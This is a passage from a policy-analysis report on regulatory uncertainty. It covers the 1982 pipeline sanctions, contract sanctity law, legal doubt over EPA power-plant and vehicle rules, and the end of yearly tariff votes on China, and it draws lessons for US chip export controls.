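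European companies were building much of the pipeline's equipment with American technology, so Washington had to decide whether to restrict them too. The State Department used the threat of restrictions to bargain, offering to leave the Europeans' contracts alone if their governments made credit more expensive for the Soviet Union. By May 1982 the main Western economies had agreed to charge Moscow higher interest. But the Defense Department and the National Security Council had never accepted the deal, and Reagan declined to honour a connected understanding about supporting the French franc. President Mitterrand then announced that France would do no more. On 18 June Reagan extended the sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), to foreign companies using American patents and licences.

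The threat of sanctions had some effect while the allies believed they could avoid them. Once Washington imposed the sanctions anyway, the allies had nothing to gain by cooperating. Kydland and Prescott's time-inconsistency problem usually concerns a government that promises to keep a policy, but here a government could not credibly promise to refrain from one.

The grain decision made European governments even angrier. Washington was asking them to give up industrial contracts a year after Reagan had reopened grain sales for American farmers, and it refused to restore the grain embargo. Japan had a similar grievance. In 1981 Reagan asked the Japanese government to keep Komatsu from selling pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union. Nephew recounts that Japan agreed, and that ten days later the Commerce Department licensed Caterpillar, Komatsu's American competitor, to make the same export.

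European companies at first moved towards complying to keep their American business, but their governments stopped them. At the end of July the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told the House of Commons that it was "wrong" for one very powerful nation to stop companies fulfilling existing contracts. France threatened to requisition the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American engineering company, and fulfil its order. Other governments also told their firms to ignore the sanctions, and a Dutch court ordered the subsidiary of another American company to deliver equipment it had sold for Soviet use. Washington then barred the offending firms from American trade. This also hurt their American partners, and in September the US House of Representatives considered a bill to end the sanctions, but the bill failed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

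By then, the sanctions were unlikely to stop the pipeline. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* judged it most likely that the French company Alsthom-Atlantique would make 40 American-designed turbine rotors for the Soviet Union under an existing contract. Moscow would face much difficulty only if it had to rely mainly on its own industry.

### Withdrawal and what followed

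Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, saying in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982) that an agreement with the allies now provided for "stronger and more effective measures". The allies were to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied other energy sources, tighten controls on strategic technology, and harmonise their credit policies. Reporters asked Reagan that day whether this was a surrender. The British and French foreign ministers described the withdrawal as a unilateral American decision, and National Security Council minutes held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation partly support this account. On 9 November, Secretary of State George Shultz told the council that the allies had carefully avoided discussing the pipeline sanctions in the talks, and that agreement on other issues let them feel they were not negotiating under duress.

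Coordination did improve afterwards. Western governments already set common limits on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee, or COCOM, and in 1984 its members agreed tighter rules for computers. Congress encouraged them in 1985 by dropping licence requirements for low-level American technology going to COCOM countries. The June extension of the sanctions probably added little, because the allies had already raised interest rates for the Soviet Union before it, and the later progress came after Washington withdrew it. Defenders of the sanctions could still say that the crisis forced the allies to take trade with Moscow seriously.

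American suppliers lost business because of the sanctions. European companies signed $1.5 billion of contracts with the Soviet Union in the six months after the sanctions ended, while American companies found it harder to sell components to European firms that feared another embargo. Caterpillar lost its Soviet business in pipelaying machines largely to Komatsu. By Caterpillar's often-quoted account, its share of that market fell from about 85% to about 15%, while Komatsu's rose. Caterpillar cited these figures while lobbying against such controls, and the decline probably also reflects licensing delays that began in 1978, when Carter tightened political control over energy equipment. Still, a buyer of heavy machines needs spare parts for years, so the Soviet Union had good reason to avoid a supplier whose government might block their delivery.

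### Protecting contracts already signed

Congress tried to repair the damage by promising buyers that the government would not block exports already under contract, a protection known as contract sanctity. It began with farm exports, in a commodity futures law that it passed in December 1982. The provision, now in the U.S. Code section *Export reporting and contract sanctity*, forbids the president to stop a farm export if the contract was signed before the ban was announced and requires delivery within 270 days of the ban.

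The rule would have made the 1980 embargo almost completely ineffective. The grain agreement's year ended on 30 September, exactly 270 days after Carter announced the embargo, so any contract for delivery in that period would have qualified.

The exceptions are wide, however. The president can override the protection during a war declared by Congress or a declared national emergency. The text does not require the emergency to be related to the exports, and the emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, has remained in force for more than four decades. A court might require a connection, but if not, presidents could have used the exception at any time since Congress wrote the rule.

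Industrial exporters did not get contract protection until the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*. In the Act, Congress found that uncertainty about export control policy "can inhibit the efforts of United States business", and it required the president to weigh the country's international reputation as a supplier before imposing a foreign policy control. The contract sanctity clause, section 6(m), protected exports under licences already issued and under contracts signed before the president reported the planned control to Congress. The clause set no delivery deadline, so exports under a long contract signed in time could continue for years after a control was imposed.

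To break such a contract, the president had to certify that a "breach of the peace" posed a serious and direct threat to American strategic interests, that stopping the exports would help to remedy it, and that the control would end when the threat did. The president could act without these findings only if Congress passed a law authorising the control. Farm goods had further protection, because many new controls on them would lapse after 60 days unless Congress approved, although a president could avoid that rule by banning all trade with a country.

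Section 6(m)'s main weakness was that it covered only foreign policy controls under the 1979 Act, not controls imposed for national security. In *Enrolled Bill S. 883* (Roberts, 1985), John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and now the chief justice, noted that the president could still restrict exports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a separate law for national emergencies, without meeting any of the new conditions. The White House budget office also advised Reagan that "breach of the peace" was broad enough to allow the breaking of contracts when strategic interests were at risk.

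### What survives under ECRA

The rule protecting farm export contracts is still law, but Congress dropped the one for industrial goods. The 1979 Act lapsed in 1994, and presidents continued its system under emergency powers until ECRA replaced it in 2018, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Enacts the Export Controls Act of 2018* (2018) explains. ECRA has no equivalent of section 6(m). All that remains is a set of contract sanctity dates that BIS lists in the export regulations "for the guidance of exporters", mainly for sales to countries that the US government accuses of supporting terrorism. An exporter with an older contract can ask BIS to take the date into account, and BIS decides whether it applies.

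No statute therefore protects chip exporters' signed orders, as Nvidia found with the H20 in April 2025. Even section 6(m) would probably not have helped, because BIS justifies its chip controls mainly on national security grounds.

Contract sanctity makes a seller's promise to deliver more credible. Suppose a foreign buyer can pay 100 for an American machine or 110 for a Japanese one, and a cancelled American order would cost the buyer 50 in delay. The buyer should choose the American machine only if the chance of cancellation is below 20%. A law that protects signed contracts brings that chance close to zero, at least for the first order. Spare parts and repeat orders can still be blocked unless the contract covers them.

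The same law weakens new controls, because a buyer who expects a restriction can sign large contracts before it arrives, much as Chinese companies did with the H20. Under a clause like section 6(m), Nvidia could have delivered all those orders after the control began. The clause also would not have stopped BIS from licensing the chip again three months later, since contract sanctity limits only the imposition of controls. It protects the exporter and its customer, but gives an ally deciding whether to match a control no assurance that Washington will keep it in place.

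Sparing existing contracts might still help some controls to last. The State and Commerce Departments wanted to apply the pipeline sanctions only to foreign companies' future deals, and Thatcher objected to breaking existing ones. A narrower measure would have given European governments less reason to resist and American companies less reason to lobby Congress, but it would also have let the Soviet Union receive most of the turbines. Such a compromise would have helped the grain embargo less, because American farmers wanted new sales as well as the old ones, and Reagan had promised to restore both.

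## Power-plant and car emission rules

The Soviet cases show that buyers and allies lost trust in American controls, but not how the same firms would have behaved if they had trusted those controls. Air-pollution rules come closer to showing this. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes them under the Clean Air Act, and states and companies usually sue. Sometimes a lawsuit puts a rule in doubt for some plants while leaving it fairly certain for others, so researchers can compare the two groups.

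### Coal plants waiting for a ruling

In May 2005 EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered power plants in 28 eastern states. Coal plants already had to hand in one permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they released, and the rule required plants in those states to hand in two from January 2010. A plant could prepare by building a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust and is expensive to install but cheap to run. It could instead buy low-sulphur coal or extra permits, which cost more over time, but it could stop buying them whenever it wanted.

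Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the region, argued in court that their pollution did little harm to their neighbours and that the rule should not cover them. In December 2008 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, kept Florida and Texas under the rule but exempted Minnesota. Other lawsuits threatened the whole rule and created the same uncertainty for every plant in the region, but plants in these three states had an extra reason to doubt that the rule would apply to them. The economist Jackson Dorsey used this difference as a natural experiment. In *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), Dorsey found that plants less likely to face the rule cut pollution by 13% less on average, and that delayed investment added $124 million to the cost of compliance.

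*Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017), an earlier draft, follows 1,161 coal-burning units, of which 81 were in the three states, 880 elsewhere in the region and 200 outside it. After EPA announced the rule, units in the region cut their sulphur dioxide by about 0.14 pounds per million British thermal units of fuel, relative to units outside. The reduction was about 0.13 pounds smaller in the three states, so on average units there behaved almost as if there were no rule. Among units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to install one by 2009. They seem to have bought cleaner coal instead, though the evidence for that is weaker. Units in Florida and Texas became more likely than the others to add a scrubber in 2010, when about enough time had passed since the ruling to build one.

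Dorsey matched the three states' plants with similar plants elsewhere and still found a gap of about 0.10 pounds. The matching was needed because the three states' plants were younger, at 27 years old on average against 40, and in 2004 they already polluted half as much per unit of fuel, so they had fewer easy cuts to make. Comparing plants run by the same companies gave a larger gap, and plants in the three states had not lagged under an earlier sulphur programme. When Dorsey kept only states with a similar political set-up, the gap stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant, because that test dropped three quarters of the data.

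The cost estimate is less certain than the pollution result. The draft estimate was $252 million, twice the published figure. It was net of about $81 million that Minnesota's plants saved by holding back on equipment the court later said they did not need.

The effect also depended on who would pay for the equipment. Some power companies sell at prices set by a state commission, which usually lets them recover the cost of new equipment from customers. Others sell at market prices and bear the risk themselves. The extra uncertainty affected the regulated companies' emissions about a third as much as it affected the others'. A company that can pass the cost of a wasted investment on to its customers has less to gain from waiting.

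Strictly, the study measures a lower chance of being regulated, which differs slightly from general uncertainty but is close to p in the earlier model. It also suggests that waiting was so attractive because a plant could always buy another permit, which kept the penalty for delay (d in that model) small. When d is small, even modest doubt is enough to make a plant put off spending.

### A repeal in one field and investment in another

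Dorsey studied doubt about one particular rule, while Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, asked whether states that have repealed one policy have more trouble getting firms to act on the next. The new policy was the renewable portfolio standard, which requires electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from sources such as wind. The old one was restructuring, which opened state electricity markets to competition. According to slides from an early version, Fabrizio (2011), *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, 24 states passed restructuring laws between 1996 and 2001, and eight later repealed them.

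After adopting a renewable standard, states that had not repealed electricity restructuring went from adding about 28 megawatts of renewable capacity a year to adding 204. States that had repealed it went from 45 to 108. With controls for electricity prices, population, politics and other policies, the standard had a clear effect in the first group and no detectable effect in the second.

The slides' numbers are preliminary, though the published article finds an effect in the same direction. The sample is small, with 49 states and only eight repeals. States that repeal a market reform may also differ from others in ways that deter wind developers. Fabrizio found no sign of different trends before the standards were introduced, and got similar results when predicting repeal from features of state government such as elected utility commissioners.

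Repealing a state's standard did not reduce projects built to meet demand created by neighbouring states' standards, which makes the explanation more believable. A developer who can sell across the border depends less on the home state's promises, much as Nvidia could find other buyers for the H200 but had few for the H20.

According to Harvard University, a working paper by the economist James Stock and co-authors finds similar harm nationally from swings in clean-energy subsidies and from lawsuits over emission rules. National data can't isolate the cause as well as Dorsey's border states can, so the paper is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

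### The mercury rule under doubt

EPA issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in 2012. Coal- and oil-fired power plants had to cut mercury and other toxic pollutants by 2015, or 2016 with an extension that EPA widely granted. States and companies sued, and in June 2015 the Supreme Court held that EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate. The rule stayed in force while EPA worked on a new justification.

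*Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2022) estimates how likely plant owners thought the federal rule was to be enforced. Among companies that sell at market prices, it compares closures under the federal rule with closures in states that had their own mercury standards, which faced little legal doubt. If plants under the federal rule were less likely to close, their owners presumably thought it less likely to last. The paper estimates that owners were certain of enforcement in 2012, gave it only a 43% chance in 2014, and were almost certain again in 2015.

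These beliefs are inferred from a model, not from a survey of owners. Still, the low point raises the question of why anyone bought equipment. In the earlier model, a firm facing a 57% chance of repeal should comply early only if being late would cost it an extra 1.3 times the price of compliance. Lateness was never likely to cost that much under the sulphur rule. Firms had reason to doubt both rules, but waiting was much riskier under the mercury rule, because a plant without the equipment could not lawfully run. Being late could mean months of lost sales or permanent closure.

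More surprisingly, the study also found that if the government had settled the question in 2012, the owners' expected profits would have been $1.39 billion higher, but so would pollution. The additional sulphur dioxide, about 53 million pounds over thirty years, would have caused between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion in harm.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues explain the result with an example. A plant would earn $50 million over its remaining life with no rule. The equipment the rule requires costs $200 million, and there is an even chance that the courts will uphold the rule. If the owner has to decide before the ruling, the plant's expected value is 50 minus half of 200, a loss of $50 million, so it closes. If the ruling came first, the plant would close only half the time. A healthier plant that would earn $150 million without the rule has an expected value of $50 million before the ruling,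 so it stays open, whereas with an early ruling it would close half the time. Many coal plants were close to shutting down in those years, so uncertainty on balance led to more closures, which cut pollution.

Doubt about a rule therefore weakens it if it works by getting firms to build something, but can strengthen it if it works when firms leave.

### Companies that had paid

Virtually all the plants had complied with the mercury rule by April 2016. Two years later the Trump administration was reconsidering the finding on which the rule rested. In July 2018 the Clean Energy Group (2018), a coalition of electricity companies, joined the main trade associations and two unions in a letter asking EPA to keep the rule "in place and effective". Plant owners had already spent more than $18 billion on compliance. The same industry had fought the standards in court earlier in the decade, according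 to E&E News' *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule*.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that American Electric Power, one of the largest power companies, had spent more than $1 billion since 2011 on the mercury rule and related limits, and had closed nearly 7,300 megawatts of coal plants at 11 sites in 2015 and 2016. The company could not undo the spending or the closures. Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018) reports that American Electric Power, Duke Energy and others wanted to keep the rule because, they said, they could not recoup the money.

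The companies were largely protecting payments they had yet to receive. State commissions were still deciding how much of the equipment's cost companies could charge to customers, and a federal finding that the equipment had never been needed could have given the commissions a reason to refuse. This argument in the letter is better than the literal one about money already spent, which is gone whether or not the rule survives. States were also counting on the equipment in their own air-quality plans.

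In 2020 EPA withdrew the finding but kept the limits, so plants still had to run their equipment. The Biden administration moved to restore the finding, and a joint letter that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published in April 2022 welcomed the move as a source of "regulatory and business certainty".

Later changes to the 2012 rule came close to testing the idea that firms protect a rule they have paid to comply with. In 2024 the Biden administration tightened the limit on fine particles, which carry metals such as arsenic and lead, required plants to monitor these particles continuously, and held plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, to the mercury limit for other coal. EPA repealed all three changes in February 2026, but its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) calls the original rule "highly effective" and says the agency will keep enforcing it.

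The 2012 standards, which the industry had already paid to meet, have therefore survived two Trump administrations so far, while the 2024 rule was rescinded before most plants had to do anything to comply. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) reports that the president had already exempted most of the plants until July 2029. Opponents of the repeal cited EPA's own finding that 93% of the industry already met the new particle limit. Those plants had little reason to defend the limit, because they met it without new controls and so had little investment to protect. It mattered mainly to the plants that did not yet meet it, and they were better off without it.

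The particle limit's high cost for the pollution it removed could also explain the repeal, as could EPA's 2020 judgment that the remaining cancer risk under the 2012 rule was low. The Biden administration itself estimated that the 2024 changes would cost $790 million over ten years, about twice the health and climate benefits it could price, though it argued that the benefits it could not price were significant. EPA estimated that the repeal would save $670 million but did not put a dollar value on the added pollution.

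### A goal met without the rule

The Obama administration issued the Clean Power Plan in 2015 to cut carbon dioxide from power plants, mostly by shifting generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The government expected the plan to raise electricity prices and close dozens of coal plants, according to the Supreme Court (2022). The Court suspended it in February 2016, before it took effect, and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019.

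The industry met the plan's goal anyway. The plan aimed to cut power-sector emissions to about a third below their 2005 level by 2030, and NRDC (2020), an environmental group, calculated that they were already 33% below that level in 2019. By 2020 the drop was 38%, according to the Environmental Integrity Project, although the pandemic contributed. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA had lacked the power to write the plan. The dissenting justices also noted that the industry had met the goal anyway, in a passage quoted by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

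Cheap gas and falling wind and solar prices drove much of the change. The Environmental Integrity Project also credits rules that made coal plants pay for pollution controls, which would include the mercury rule. Companies had to obey that rule, and it may well have done more for the plan's goal than the plan did. The change therefore doesn't show that the repeal did no harm or that announcing the plan was enough. A binding limit would have mattered more in later years, once the easy emission cuts had been made.

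Dorsey's draft quotes a court filing by a group of power producers who opposed the plan's suspension, saying it was keeping them from making major investments. The filing can't show how much more they would have built without the suspension.

The utilities' main association sued to block the Biden administration's 2024 carbon standards, which would have required some power plants to capture their carbon dioxide. EPA sent its final repeal of the standards to the White House for review in May 2026 (Chemnick, 2026, *Power plant rule repeal enters White House review*). Companies had not yet spent heavily to meet the standards, so few had a reason to object to the repeal.

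### Car standards under three presidents

Car rules have swung further than power-plant rules. EPA limited the average greenhouse-gas emissions of each manufacturer's new vehicles, so a company could meet a tight limit by selling more electric cars alongside its petrol ones. Companies take several years to develop a new model and then sell it for several more.

| Rule | Administration | Model years | Planned cut in emissions | What became of it |
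|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Obama | 2017–2025 | About 5% a year | Weakened in 2020 |
| 2020 | Trump | 2021–2026 | About 1.5% a year | Tightened in 2021 |
| 2021 | Biden | 2023–2026 | Roughly 5% to 10% a year | Repealed in 2026 |
| 2024 | Biden | 2027–2032 | Nearly half by 2032 | Repealed in 2026 |

Some carmakers looked to California for more stable rules. The Clean Air Act lets the state set its own car standards if EPA grants a waiver, and other states may adopt them. In July 2019, when the federal government was about to loosen its rule, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to cut emissions across their national sales by 3.7% a year through model year 2026. Volvo joined later. The 3.7% rate was between those of the Obama rule and the coming Trump rule, so the agreement was a reasonable hedge for a company that expected a change of president. A new president could not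 cancel the commitment, because the companies had made it to California.

The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies and closed it within months without taking action. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the federal government in a lawsuit over California's powers. General Motors withdrew within three weeks of the 2020 election, and the other two followed early in 2021. When the Biden administration issued its stricter rule that December, the companies that had signed were better prepared.

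But an agreement like this lasts only while the companies have a reason to honour it. In 2023 truck makers promised California that they would meet its standards even if a court or the federal government struck them down. In August 2025, after the federal government had done so, four of them sued to get out of the agreement.

### Repeals that are hard to undo

Congress overturned California's waivers in the spring of 2025, including the one for its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, although GAO had said the waivers were not rules under the Act. As part of this dispute, the Senate voted on John Thune's point of order on 21 May 2025. Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June, and California and other states sued the same day.

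A year later GAO decided that the Act did cover the non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, but neither chamber voted. In both cases, the majority's wishes seem to have mattered more than the legal opinion.

In July 2025 Congress also cut the penalty for missing the separate federal fuel-economy standards to zero, including for past model years for which the government had not yet sent a penalty notice. Carmakers that had missed the standards in those years owed nothing, while those that had paid to comply, often by buying credits from Tesla, got no refund. Like a tax amnesty, this gives carmakers a reason to take the next standard less seriously.

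Both measures are harder to reverse than an ordinary repeal. The Congressional Review Act bars EPA from granting substantially the same waiver unless a new law authorizes it, and only Congress can restore the penalty. Opponents of strict standards used the kind of legal protection that McNollgast and Moe describe to make a repeal last.

On 12 February 2026, EPA took its largest step by withdrawing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the basis of nearly all federal climate rules (Daly, *Trump's EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change*, 2026). The same rule removed the federal greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles from model year 2012 onwards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* (2026).

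EPA based the final rule on legal arguments about what the Clean Air Act allows, and did not attack the science, as E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (2026) notes. This could make the repeal last longer. A later EPA could answer a scientific argument with new evidence, but if the courts accept that the Act gives EPA no power to regulate these emissions, only Congress can grant it. The approach is also risky for the administration, because a court that rejects the legal reading would remove the repeal's main support.

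Opponents had sued by 18 February, according to a headline on the Environmental Defense Fund's page *Restarting Dirty Coal Plants Will Mean More Pollution, Health Harms, Higher Costs*. Power companies had mixed feelings about the change. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group critical of utilities, writes that the companies' association wanted EPA to keep its authority over greenhouse gases but set weak limits, partly because federal regulation shields its members from climate lawsuits. Some firms will defend a regulator's power because they find the existing law useful, even if they have spent nothing on compliance.

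### What the carmakers' write-downs measure

Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion in December 2025, mostly on its electric-vehicle business. General Motors announced charges totaling about $7.6 billion in October 2025 and January 2026. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Fiat, announced about €22 billion in February 2026 and attributed roughly two thirds of it to changes in its product plans to suit customers and the new American emission rules.

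The companies announced these charges before EPA's repeal was final, so they were responding to other causes or to the expected repeal. Demand for electric cars was lower than they had expected, the federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers had ended on 30 September 2025, and the standards were being rolled back.

Timing helps a little in separating the effects of weak demand, the lost tax credit and the repeal of EPA's limits. Ford cancelled a large electric SUV in August 2024, at a cost of up to $1.9 billion, when buyers could still get the credit and EPA had just issued its strictest standards. Demand was therefore a problem before any reversal. Electric cars then reached a record of about a tenth of new-car sales in the third quarter of 2025, as buyers hurried to use the credit, and fell to around 6% in the fourth. EPA's limits were formally in force throughout, so the lost credit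 explains that fall much better than the repeal of the limits does.

The standards mattered more for planning. Under a limit on average emissions, each electric car sold lets its manufacturer sell more petrol cars or buy fewer credits, so it is worth more to the company than its sale price. In an invented example, an electric car costs $50,000 to make and deliver, buyers will pay $42,000 for it, the tax credit adds $7,500, and the sale saves the company $4,000 in compliance costs, leaving a profit of $3,500. The company would lose $4,000 a car without the tax credit, $500 without the standard, and $8,000 without either.

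Either change alone would have turned a profit into a loss, so a company that cancels a model after both can truthfully blame either one. Weak demand and the lost credit probably explain most of the fall in sales. The end of the standards probably explains why companies would no longer sell at a loss, and so wrote off models and factories they might otherwise have kept going.

### How often repeals fail in court

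The best-known count of the first Trump administration's wins and losses in court comes from the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University's law school. It tracked lawsuits over agency actions in fields from the environment to immigration and found that the administration lost roughly 80% of them, while agencies under earlier presidents typically lost about 30%. The centre counted a case as lost if a court ruled against the agency or if the agency withdrew the action after being sued. Agencies often lost because they had skipped a required step or had not properly explained their decisions.

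The count covers only challenged actions, and opponents pick weak targets and friendly courts. It also gives a short delay to a minor rule the same weight as the repeal of a major one. So the count does not mean that any given repeal has an 80% chance of failing.

A court defeat for the new rule does not necessarily bring the old one back, either. The Trump administration replaced the Clean Power Plan with a much weaker rule. According to AEI, a conservative think tank, the D.C. Circuit struck down the replacement on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term. The Clean Power Plan did not return, and power companies never had to meet it during those four years.

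Since 2025 the administration has relied more on methods that are hard to challenge in court. Congress overturned the waivers and the penalties, the president exempted power plants from rules still in force, and agencies issued many rules without public comment. In June 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a policy nationwide, and it has often let contested policies continue while lawsuits proceed. It is too early to conclude much from a second-term tally, because the largest environmental repeals date from 2026 and the courts took more than three years to resolve the challenge to the Clean Air Interstate Rule.

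The ordinary legal weaknesses remain. Hart-Curran points out that EPA repealed the 2024 mercury standard without evaluating any level between it and the 2012 standard, and that sixteen states had objected to this. The Reagan administration lost the airbag case partly because of a similar omission.

### What carries over to chip controls

Chip exporters are more like carmakers than like utilities. Utilities had already paid most of their compliance costs. Carmakers had invested billions in electric vehicles, but their main trade group still supported overturning California's waivers because the standards would have cost them more each year. The main cost of a chip control is lost sales, which continue until the control ends, so exporters have a lasting reason to want repeal. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on the H20 and still lobbied for looser rules.

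A control is more likely to gain defenders among firms that make a one-time investment that is worthwhile only because of the control. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a data-centre company might turn away Chinese customers and build a system to verify its users' identities. It would then have a reason to want the rule applied to its competitors too. There are probably few such firms so far, and officials could create more by asking companies to put equipment or systems in place early.

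Fabrizio's finding applies more directly because it concerns a government's reputation across different policies. Within a year, exporters saw BIS drop the Diffusion Rule, restrict and then reopen H20 exports, and suspend the Affiliates Rule. If they respond as wind developers did, they will invest less in complying with the remote-access rule, even if that rule is sound. Eight states' experience with electricity is thin evidence for the size of the effect, but an effect in that direction is plausible, especially because chip firms can't count on courts to block a repeal.

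The mercury study suggests that doubt about whether a control will last would do harm where officials need firms to build something, such as ownership checks, or need allies to pass matching rules. Doubt can help a control meant to get American sellers out of the Chinese market, since Nvidia stopped counting on those sales.

The role of the courts is the main part of the power-plant case that does not carry over to chip controls. Judges created much of the doubt in Dorsey's study, but they also ended it, and plants in Florida and Texas installed scrubbers once they had a ruling. A ruling would not end the doubt for chip exporters. BIS can change a control the day after a court upholds it, so exporters always have some reason to wait.

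Chip export controls also have no state-level counterpart, because American states cannot license exports. Carmakers could commit themselves to California's rules, which cover a large market, and some coal plants faced state mercury standards that were firmer than the federal one. The nearest substitute for chips is a control that an ally has adopted for its own reasons, as the Netherlands and Japan have done with chipmaking equipment.

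Finally, a coal plant cannot move, so regulators know where to find it and its owner can only comply, pay or close. A Chinese company that rents computing power can switch data centres, and new ones can be built in other countries. When BIS introduced licence requirements for five countries in November 2026, buyers and brokers could start looking for a country the requirements did not cover.

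## Tariffs on Chinese goods: a 2000 statute and the 2025 emergency duties

In the 1990s, American companies that traded with China faced uncertainty because Congress decided every year whether to keep tariffs on Chinese goods low. In 2000 Congress made the low rates permanent. The tariffs importers paid hardly changed, so the changes in trade and employment that followed mainly reflect the end of that uncertainty. In 2025 President Trump brought the uncertainty back by using emergency powers to change the tariffs on China repeatedly. The Supreme Court later ruled that those powers did not cover tariffs.

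### A vote every year

The United States has two sets of tariffs. The lower set, which American law calls normal trade relations, applies to most trading partners, and the higher set dates from the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. From 1980, presidents gave China the lower rates one year at a time, and Congress could object. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the House of Representatives voted every year on whether to revoke those rates. It voted to revoke them in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate never agreed.

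If China had lost its status, the average tariff on its goods would have jumped from 4% to more than 30%. In 1993 the heads of 340 firms, including General Motors, IBM and Boeing, wrote to President Clinton that the yearly threat of this increase made trade and investment in China too risky. A representative of the toy maker Mattel later told a House committee that the risk might be small but that the consequences would be "catastrophic", since toys would face a 70% duty.

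The act of Congress on permanent normal trade relations with China became law in October 2000. It took effect on 1 January 2002, just after China joined the World Trade Organization.

### What Chinese exporters did once the threat ended

Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, measured the effect by comparing industries. The law removed the threat for every Chinese product, but the threat had been much bigger for some than for others. For each of 3,211 industries, they calculated the share of profit that a Chinese exporter would have lost if the higher rates had applied:

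1 − (τ₁/τ₂)³,

where τ₁ is one plus the low tariff, τ₂ is one plus the high tariff, and the power of three reflects how readily buyers switch when a price rises. With tariffs of 4% and 31%, the loss is about half the profit. A firm must spend money it can't recover to enter a foreign market, such as the cost of finding buyers and meeting their standards, so a threat of that size gives it reason to wait.

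In the average industry, Chinese exports to the United States grew about 3.6-fold between 2000 and 2005. They grew about 21% more in the more threatened two thirds of industries than in the rest, and this gap opened only in 2002. Much else changed in China in those years, so Handley and Limão checked whether the same products also did better elsewhere. The American threat was unrelated to Chinese exports to the European Union or Japan. It was also unrelated to American imports from Taiwan, which joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002 but had never faced a yearly vote.

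Their most useful test examines why firms waited. They estimated which industries have high entry costs by looking at how strongly exporting in one year predicts exporting in the next. The effect appeared only in those industries, as the option to wait would predict.

Handley and Limão conclude that ending the uncertainty over tariffs raised Chinese exports to the United States by about 38%, more than a third of the growth in those years. In their model, Chinese firms' entry and investment in exporting rose by more than 80%. The threat of higher tariffs had reduced exports as much as an extra tariff of about 5% would have, although the tariff importers actually paid averaged only 4%.

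Handley and Limão attribute about 71% of the export gain to the narrower spread of possible tariffs. They attribute the rest to a lower expected tariff, because a 4% rate that might rise to 31% is higher on average than a fixed 4% rate.

### American factory jobs

The same certainty encouraged American companies to move production. *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Pierce and Schott, 2016) compares American industries by the gap between their low and high tariff rates. Nearly 80% of the variation in that gap comes from rates set in 1930, so Congress can't have designed the gap around the industries that were shrinking seventy years later.

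American factories employed around 18 million people from 1965 to 2000, then lost 18% of those jobs between March 2001 and March 2007. When industries are ranked by the size of their tariff gap, one three quarters of the way up lost about 8% more of its jobs than one a quarter of the way up. Across manufacturing, employment fell by about 14% relative to a hypothetical industry with no gap. That figure isn't the share of all losses that the law caused, because the method compares industries with one another and can't measure the law's effect on the least exposed ones. The European Union had given China permanent low tariffs in 1980, and European factories making the same products show no such pattern.

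Handley and Limão's model produces a far smaller loss, just over 1% of American manufacturing jobs. Their figure is a total, while Pierce and Schott's is relative. Handley and Limão's model also covers Chinese exporters competing with American firms, whereas Pierce and Schott found signs that American firms had moved their own production to China. The direction of the effect is well established, but its size is much less certain.

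Companies found the promise of the 2000 statute believable enough to begin acting before it took effect. A commission set up by Congress counted more than eighty corporations that announced moves to China between October 2000 and April 2001. The number of announcements rose from two a month at first to nineteen a month by April.

### How much doubt the law removed

Handley and Limão infer that Chinese exporters saw a 13% annual chance of losing the low rates. In *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024) used monthly import figures and put the chance at about 3.2%.

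The difference can determine whether a firm invests. Suppose a Chinese firm can spend 100 to enter the American market, where it would earn 18 a year at the low tariff and 9 at the high one. It has an 85% chance of surviving each year, the rate Handley and Limão use. With no threat of the high tariff, entering is worth 120 on average. If the high tariff has a 13% chance each year of being imposed permanently, entering is worth about 95, so the firm stays out. If the chance is 3.2%, entering is worth about 111, so the firm enters.

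At the lower figure, the threat would have deterred only firms close to the margin and would explain less of the export boom. The two estimates may describe different firms, because monthly imports reflect the choices of firms already trading. An earlier version of the stockpiling study, also called *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, found that buyers responded mostly to the higher tariff they expected and only slightly to uncertainty itself. That finding is difficult to reconcile with the 71% above, unless uncertainty affects a firm's decision to enter more than the timing of its orders.

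As a cruder measure, Pierce and Schott counted articles mentioning China, uncertainty and the yearly renewal in three large newspapers. The count peaked in the early 1990s and in 2000, and fell almost to zero after the law passed.

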